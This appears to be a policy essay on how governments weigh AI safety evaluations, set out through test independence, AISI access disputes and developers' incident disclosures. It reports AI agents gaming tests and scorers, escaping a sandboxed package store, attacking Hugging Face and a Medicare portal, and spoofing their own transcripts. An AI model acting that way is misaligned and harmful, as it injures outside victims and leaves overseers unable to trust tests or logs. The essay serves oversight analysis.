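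The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, introduced the second source to the DIA. He claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. In May 2002 the DIA warned other agencies that he was a fabricator, but it neither withdrew his report nor attached the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning. By July analysts were using the report again. It went into the October estimate and then into Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. The CIA later found no evidence that the exile group had coached Curveball.

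The third source described fermentation units mounted on trucks and railway cars. The public version of the Commission's report gives almost no other details about him. In September 2002 British intelligence also received a report of fermentation systems that could travel by road or rail. The informant said they were supposedly for making a protein supplement. He was suspicious of them but did not connect them with germ warfare. The British government still treated his report as support for Curveball's. His description is so similar to the third source's that both may have come from the same person, but nothing published confirms this.

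A CIA summary from December 2002 listed further reasons to believe Curveball. One was that several foreign services had judged the core of his reporting reliable. But services that had read the same reports were all judging the same witness, and a service that still supported him would not give details of any other sources who might support his account. Another reason was that UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents about "mobile fermentation". The documents were independent of Curveball, but they showed only that Iraq had discussed the idea. The inspectors had also mentioned the idea in a January 1999 report. If several people used that report to invent stories, their stories would match even if they had never met.

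### What three reports are worth

Suppose an official thinks a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three reports then support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the official multiplies the odds by 4 three times and gets 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If all three repeat a single source, the official should multiply only once, which gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50 per cent.

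Usually the official can't be sure whether several reports come from independent sources or repeat a single one. To see why this matters, suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are true, and that each source would report a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Three independent sources would all support about 102 of the true claims and about 6 of the false ones. If two of the three reports were copied from the first, all three would support 160 true claims and 160 false ones.

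| Chance that all three reports have one origin | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the reports share a single origin raises the official's remaining doubt from 6 per cent to 17. Three independent sources rarely make the same mistake, but a single source is wrong much more often, and reports copied from it repeat its errors.

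Testers of AI models can also make the same mistake without copying each other. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its developer, a private evaluator and a government institute may all judge it safer than it is, even though each has written its own test. Records of the model's ordinary use would help more than a fourth tester with the same access.

### Following one claim about GPT-6 Astra

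OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol shows how several documents can be partly independent.

| Step | What it added | What it inherited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | Tests on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff | The company supplied the model, the records and the monitoring system |
| Apollo Research's tests | A simulated research task, and a warning that Astra often suspected a test | Three days of access from OpenAI, which reported the results in its card |
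| AISI's report | A simulation in which Astra made more unrequested supply-chain attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol | A pre-release model from OpenAI |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Nothing, because it came out seven months before Astra | Nothing |

Apollo and AISI designed their own tests and got contrasting results. Astra falsified data less often than the older model but attacked outside targets more often. Both results can be right, since a model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. An official who wrote that three sources had confirmed OpenAI's claim would hide this disagreement and overstate the number of independent sources.

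An international panel of scientists writes the International AI Safety Report (last row) for governments, mainly by reviewing published research. If a later edition repeats these findings about Astra, officials will have another document that mentions them but no new test.

### When an evaluator's own measurement fails

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how a developer's evidence can be published under an evaluator's name. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. But the model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

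METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it excluded those attempts, it estimated 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

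METR disclosed all this, and its conclusion may well be correct. But if OpenAI reached the same conclusion, officials could not count the two as independent reports, because METR had relied partly on OpenAI's scores after its own measurement failed. AISI's hacking tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would not provide independent confirmation either, since they measured a different ability.

Evaluators usually depend on the developer for access and disclosures when it keeps its model's weights private. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and labels 12 of them as partnerships, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, which had no company involvement, all concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

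### The contracts before embedding

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the terms on which outsiders tested its models before any of them worked inside the company. OpenAI offered every tester compensation, in money or free use of its models, that did not depend on the results. Some testers, including METR, declined payment.

Testers also signed confidentiality agreements. One contract excerpt classed unreleased models, their outputs, and any work testers produced using them as confidential, and required OpenAI's written approval before publication. Another made the terms of the agreement confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidential information. That can prevent mistakes, but when a company corrects a tester's facts, some of the facts in the report come from the company.

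OpenAI gave testers selected results from its own evaluations to show the improvements it was seeing. Testers who know the company's score in advance may stop looking for errors once their own score matches it. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published, the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of having them repeat an expensive experiment. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments. Such a review can improve a test, but it does not give officials a second result.

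In August 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5 with the help of an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later said that the published evaluation left out some of the checklist's details and wording, but that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

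METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and this time it published a summary of them. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. An outside tester needs this information but has little means of checking it. If OpenAI had suppressed an ability without realising it, its own scores and METR's could both have been too low for the same reason.

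A company can also influence a test by paying someone to write it. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch disclosed this only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions, although it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

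None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the answers. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested an earlier version on a different set of problems, probably with more computing power. The secrecy still did damage, because readers in December could not know that the company reporting the score had paid for the test and seen much of it.

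By June 2026 OpenAI was also telling METR about incidents during internal use of its models, which customers cannot see. The contract had changed less, and METR warned readers that OpenAI could still legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR said it had not changed any conclusion as a result of OpenAI's review. Agreements made that autumn for evaluators inside the companies let some of them report what a developer refused to confirm.

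### Separate judges of the same evidence

Evaluators can reply that people with the same access can still reach different judgments. The IAEA's inspectors had the same forged papers as everyone else, but they rejected the papers after checking the dates and signatures.

METR (2026) similarly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about internal use of the model, but the survey had too few participants and offered only coarse answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

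METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR therefore gave officials more than a second endorsement, because it based its agreement partly on different evidence.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the same model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it disputed how much Anthropic's alignment tests could reveal. The model might have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour.

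These cases are good evidence that evaluators don't simply repeat what developers tell them, but they don't make the underlying evidence any more complete. A second reader can find a miscounted survey answer or an impossible date, but is much less likely to notice a test record that the company never handed over. For a similar review in October 2025, METR saw drafts and other material from Anthropic, and it followed up on the company's assurances by sending written questions and interviewing staff. Such questions can reveal missing facts, though the company still supplies the answers.

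Evaluators and governments can also share blind spots. METR is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Their cooperation makes sense because few people know how to test these models. But if AISI used one of METR's tests and got the same result, officials would learn that METR had run the test properly, but not whether the test was a good one.

### What each report would need to disclose

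Officials could judge most of this themselves if every published evaluation came with a short statement of where its evidence came from. It would need to cover:

- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and whether other testers used the same version
- which results the evaluator produced and which it took from the developer or anyone else
- each assurance the developer gave, and whether anyone checked it
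- who supplied the elicitation methods and software tools
- whether the evaluator saw the developer's results before finishing its own tests
- who paid, who had to approve the text, and whether they removed anything

Very little of this would help an attacker or a competitor, although some developers would have to stop treating their contract terms as confidential.

The evaluator could also state what it would have concluded without the developer's results and assurances. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that might have shown that METR's own measurements did not settle the question of self-improvement. Officials could then treat two reports as largely separate if they shared only a model version, and count them as one report on any point where both relied on the same benchmark score.

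The statements would also help when someone found a mistake. In 2005 the Commission reported that American agencies still had no electronic way to trace which finished assessments had used a particular source. An AI safety institute could record from the start which sources each of its reports used. If OpenAI corrected a score, the institute would know at once which reports relied on it. It would also need the old version of the model to repeat the test, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to a model after the developer has replaced it.

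## Whether a body that needs permission can report freely

Even an evaluator that discloses the source of all its evidence could have softened its conclusions to stay on good terms with the developer. AISI needs the developer's permission to test any unreleased model, and in September 2026 it had to tell Parliament that it had not received one of the most capable models.

### A model for Americans only

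Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the model had relaxed safeguards and that only approved members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it. AISI had tested earlier Mythos models but was not given access to this one. Anthropic's announcement, quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to admit more partners, including foreign ones. AISI could not use an ordinary customer account instead, because no organisation outside the United States had access.

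The *Financial Times* reported the omission a week later. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of that report, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but could not confirm it. They had some reason to suspect this, because in June the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after officials found a way around the safeguards, and the company took the models off the world market for several weeks. During a House of Lords debate that month, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic a deadline of less than 90 minutes.

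AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. In a passage quoted by Mint, he wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. That is a fair point about the industry as a whole, but Anthropic had promoted Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the subjects AISI most needs to investigate.

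On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Two days earlier the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard.

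AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only three weeks earlier. Either American officials had already finished their own review of Astra, or the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

### Whether access resumed

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This was weak evidence that the reversal had worked, because Google makes that model and Politico's report had concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

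Better evidence came in November, when OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI's access to OpenAI's models has therefore resumed, though it may never have stopped. There seems to be no similar public confirmation that Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5.1 or a later model.

Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

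### The refusals of 2024

AISI had struggled to get early access to models before. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let AISI test them first. Anthropic had released new models that March without giving AISI early access, though it was discussing how such testing might work and had begun to share models by June. ITPro's description of Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model to bypass AISI is therefore true only of the period since Anthropic began sharing models.

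The developers' reasons for refusing in 2024 were mostly their own. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought early testing was hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Nothing in these reports suggests that the US government had asked the companies to refuse. AISI could make progress by persuading the companies, and it largely did.

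### Less time and a smaller test

A developer can also grant access but leave too little time to use it. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example.

An American review could have the same effect even if it always ended in approval. Suppose a developer finishes a model five weeks before its planned launch. If American officials take 30 days, AISI has five days left, which is enough only for automated tests. The developer could postpone the launch, but it would lose sales.

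AISI could then truthfully announce that it had tested the model before release, and the public would probably not notice that the test was narrow. A refusal is easier for outsiders to detect. Mythos 5.1 became a news story, while the short test of Sonnet 4.5 is known mainly to readers of technical papers.

### Whether AISI softens its findings

There is no public evidence that AISI has weakened a finding to please a developer. It is still reasonable to think it might, because its staff know that an offended company could refuse them access to its next model. Even without a threat from the company, a tester might choose a milder adjective, leave an embarrassing result for a later report or decide not to run a test.

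The terms on which AISI publishes would help show how freely it can report, but little is known about them. It isn't clear whether any developer can veto AISI's reports, as OpenAI could with some private testers' reports, or how often AISI changes a draft after a developer has read it.

AISI shares its results with companies. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), an AISI computer scientist explained that the companies try to fix the problems and then report back. This is sensible, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but it also gives companies a chance to argue privately for gentler wording.

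AISI's publications are the best evidence against the hypothesis. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. In August it named Anthropic and OpenAI in its report on agents that attacked outside targets. Narayan told The Indian Express that two leading models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions" that nobody had asked for.

AISI did not become noticeably quieter after the dispute over access. At the end of November, it warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter. But the passages he read out to MPs, reported in LBC's *Burnham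 warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, did not criticise any company by name. A general warning is also safer to publish, because some of the developers' own researchers have given stronger ones. The August report is better evidence of independence because it described what two particular companies' models had done.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after that report, which had embarrassed Anthropic more than OpenAI. American policy explains what happened better than retaliation does. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents itself a few days before AISI did, and it withheld the new model from every foreign organisation, not only AISI. OpenAI, which the report also named, gave AISI early access to GPT-6 Astra within the same month. Still, the timing could have led AISI's staff to suspect retaliation, and that suspicion can make testers cautious even when it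 is wrong.

Readers also cannot tell from AISI's published criticism how many critical reports, if any, it left unpublished. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their newest models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Narayan added that AISI would publish results "where possible".

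The clearest public softening came from ministers' offices, in how they discussed Anthropic's refusal to provide a model. When the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked about Mythos 5.1 in the Commons on 9 September, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said that it could also help to reduce them. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all*, said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with partners "including Anthropic". That was probably true, but the statement did not mention that Anthropic had just withheld a model. Governments have ordinary diplomatic reasons to talk like this, so it does not show that AISI's scientists alter their results.

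### Two gatekeepers

When the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, refused to let the CIA meet its informant Curveball, the CIA at least knew who had refused. The BND was part of the German state, so American leaders could have raised the matter with the German government.

AISI needs the consent of an American developer, and the American government must not object. When AISI failed to get Mythos 5.1, officials in London could not tell whether Anthropic or the White House had made the decision. They needed to know because a company might respond to a promise of better security or a faster test, while a foreign government might want something unrelated to AI. Even if the developer and the government each agreed nine times out of ten, and did so independently, AISI would get only about four models in five.

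The two may also refuse for different reasons. Anthropic has a product to sell, while the White House said it wanted to protect American computer systems first, a reasonable aim for a model that is good at finding security flaws. But a British institute that depends on both now has two parties it might hesitate to offend. A finding that embarrassed no company could still annoy an administration that has dismissed calls for international AI rules.

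A British law would solve only part of this problem. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark (2025) began her written answer, *AI Security Institute*, by restating the policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. With such powers, Britain could fine a developer for refusing to cooperate but could not overrule an American export ban. The European Commission could face the same difficulty with its right to demand a model's weights. If the US government had barred foreigners from using the model, the developer would have to disobey either the US government or the Commission.

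The American centre, CAISI, faces no obstruction from a foreign government, but it has far less money than AISI and has stopped publishing its research. If American officials alone could test a new model before release, the public would probably learn less about it.

### What developers need from governments

Supporters of partnership reply that developers depend on governments too. AISI can offer them classified expertise, and recruits some of its staff from British intelligence agencies. Governments are also customers. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports Narayan's announcement that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. A company that wants more of this work has a reason to stay on good terms with British officials.

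The reply is correct, but the dependence isn't equal. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's help and could get classified advice from American agencies, while AISI had no substitute for the model. Buying AI can also make a government more dependent on the seller. The *Financial Times* reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

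Britain did have some influence, since the White House dropped its request within three weeks. But the *Telegraph* credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited a summit King Charles hosted for ministers and technology executives. On either account, Britain succeeded through diplomacy, and a smaller country with an equally good institute might have failed.

### A log of requests and refusals

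AISI could answer many of these questions by publishing a log of its access. For each model, it would record the dates it requested and received the model, the version, how many days it had to test it and whether the safeguards were off. If a company or government refused a request, AISI would record its name and its reason. AISI would also record whether the developer read a draft and what changes the developer asked for.

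The government's objection about commercial sensitivity would be much weaker if AISI published each entry three months after the model's release. By then competitors would know that the model existed, and an attacker would gain nothing from learning that AISI had nine days with it. If an entry was still sensitive, AISI could show it privately to a parliamentary committee. That would require better contact between AISI and committees than there has been. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

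AISI could quickly learn from a log how often it lost access and how short its tests were. It would need much longer to learn whether developers punish criticism. If they normally refused one request in ten, but three in ten after a critical report, AISI would need about 60 requests made after critical reports and 60 others to demonstrate the difference by the usual statistical standards. Making that many requests might take years.

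To find out whether AISI softens its reports, an independent reviewer would have to compare its first drafts with the published versions and ask the testers why they made each change. Many of the changes would be corrections. The reviewer should look hardest at changes that made a finding milder without new evidence, and at tests that AISI planned and then dropped.

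## Whether developers' disclosures have proved complete and timely

A developer can treat its testers well and still not disclose problems that outsiders can't see. Officials need to know how complete and prompt a company's past disclosures were before they can replace the F in an Admiralty grade, which means that a source's reliability cannot be judged. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests and training. Officials can start a record of each company's disclosures with the dates on which it discovered and disclosed these break-ins.

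### Four incidents and their dates

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Victim or government learned | Public learned | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July and of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agent broke into a Medicare portal in Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
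| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | A newspaper |

The Medicare dates are Australian. In the United States it was still 18 June when the breach happened.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an autonomous AI agent attacking its systems. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days later. Google confirmed its May incident only after a newspaper reported it. Of the three developers, only Anthropic disclosed its news before anyone else did, nine days after OpenAI came forward. By then, every developer had reason to search its own records.

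Four cases are too few to rate any company's record on disclosure. The table is also biased in the industry's favor, because it can't include incidents that companies have kept secret.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI's technical report on the attack lists many earlier warning signs. OpenAI ran a store of software packages, called Artifactory, so that agents could install tools without using the open internet. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden connections.

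On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed what it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw.

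Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The company had much of the evidence, but nobody had put it together.

A developer's attestation can be wrong even when it is made in good faith. If a government had asked OpenAI's leaders in June whether the test environment was isolated, they could have sincerely but wrongly said yes. The technical report describes the hacking tests in a heading as "conducted in a secure environment", and the text beneath it explains what the controls were supposed to do. In a letter on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that the environment was isolated.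 Officials who ask about a safeguard should therefore also ask when someone last tried to break it.

### Eighty-three days before Australia heard

The Medicare breach was much smaller, but OpenAI took far longer to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in the Australian parliament.

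OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, the team emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

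OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, then at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The government added further delay. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is a fair reason to delay a press release, but a poor reason to leave a government unaware of a vulnerability in its server for a month, because anyone else could have exploited it.

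Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its old records. If Hugging Face's security staff had missed the attack, OpenAI and the Australian government might still not know about the breach.

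OpenAI's disclosures show signs of improvement. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and would notify victims before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he cited as an example another hack, which OpenAI had disclosed to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

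### Six days inside OpenAI

Three outside researchers checked part of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

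The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into by the required method. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the "flags" that prove success. But their reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the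 scorer worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read most of them. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Its analysis also tended to follow the attacking agents' version of events, and once failed to say clearly that an agent's action was plainly malicious. The researchers found no specific lie but were not confident that they would have caught one. They could not question the other model, which had done most of the attacking, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

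OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it added a set of almost 1,200 that covered nearly every agent on the board. A report based only on the first set would have been much weaker.

But OpenAI set the period investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the May message boards, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains almost none of when OpenAI knew. The 19 July date in the table relies mainly on the company's own statements.

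OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. The researchers wrote that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and acknowledged that this worry had influenced "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but their acknowledgment is direct evidence of a pressure that outsiders can only suspect at AISI.

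### California's complaint

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

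California had been asking for information since August, when Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation. His office served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

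No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the 80 are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Loss of control" might cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that took over a server. Without a definition of the term and a list of incidents, outsiders can't tell how serious the 80 cases are.

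OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he called OpenAI's work since the attack "extensive and transparent" and pointed to its technical and independent reports. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

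Both sides may be partly right. OpenAI has published a great deal about its worst incident, including much that is embarrassing. But a long report on that attack reveals little about the other incidents, and Bonta's office wanted information about all of them. If OpenAI gave the state the figure, officials can reasonably treat it as a minimum, because a company has no motive to exaggerate how often it loses control of its own agents.

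The two sides also disagree about who found the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that it detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. The two companies' emails from that weekend would probably show which account is correct.

### Ignorance, delay and concealment

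These cases are easy to lump together as a failure of transparency, but the remedies for them have little in common.

A legal deadline would have helped with only part of the delay over Medicare. A 15-day limit, like California's for critical incidents, running from 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI apparently had nothing to report because it had not looked.

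Reporting deadlines can discourage companies from looking for incidents. The deadline usually runs from when a company learns of an incident, so a company can avoid triggering it by not searching its records. Searching is also expensive. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that its review was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips. Laws with reporting deadlines therefore also need to require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs, and somebody has to check that they do.

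Concealment means that a company knows about an incident and tries to hide it from people who should be told. Better monitoring would not help, because the company already knows. To find out, officials would need compelled documents, sworn testimony or an employee willing to talk. The public evidence does not establish concealment in any of the four incidents. California's claim that OpenAI withheld information from investigators comes closest, but OpenAI disputes the state's description of it as uncooperative.

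The known dates are not enough to classify the Google case. Google may have told everyone affected in May and thought the matter too small to announce, or it may have hoped that nobody would find out. A regulator should respond very differently to these two possibilities, so it would need to know when Google's staff understood what had happened and whom they told.

### Honest reports of misleading tests

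A developer that monitors its model carefully and promptly reports everything it finds can still mislead a government, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

A model might misbehave in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 1 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.1 per cent. The developer will then announce a tenfold improvement, based on accurate figures, even though the model behaves exactly as before in everyday use.

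The numbers are invented, but Apollo Research had this problem with about half of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at the highest setting. Testers can exclude samples in which a model mentions a test, but this works only if the model writes down its suspicions, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. The error can also be in the opposite direction, as AISI acknowledged about its simulated supply-chain attacks.

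A developer can mislead officials without being biased if it unknowingly passes on false information. Germany's intelligence service, the BND, would have done the same if it had honestly relayed the lies of its Iraqi informant Curveball. Officials could spend years investigating the developer's motives without finding the fault.

The Hugging Face transcripts show that records of an agent's everyday work, the usual remedy, can be unreliable too. The agents developed a way to run one command while the transcript displayed another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All were small experiments and easy to spot. In one, the transcript showed a command to print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The researchers could not rule out that they had missed more skilful tampering. A developer that gave a regulator such a transcript would be disclosing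 a record that its own model had altered.

A government that relies on a developer's logs should ask whether agents could reach them, because logs are safest when agents cannot. In this case there is reason for concern, because agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

### Disclosures that nobody had forced

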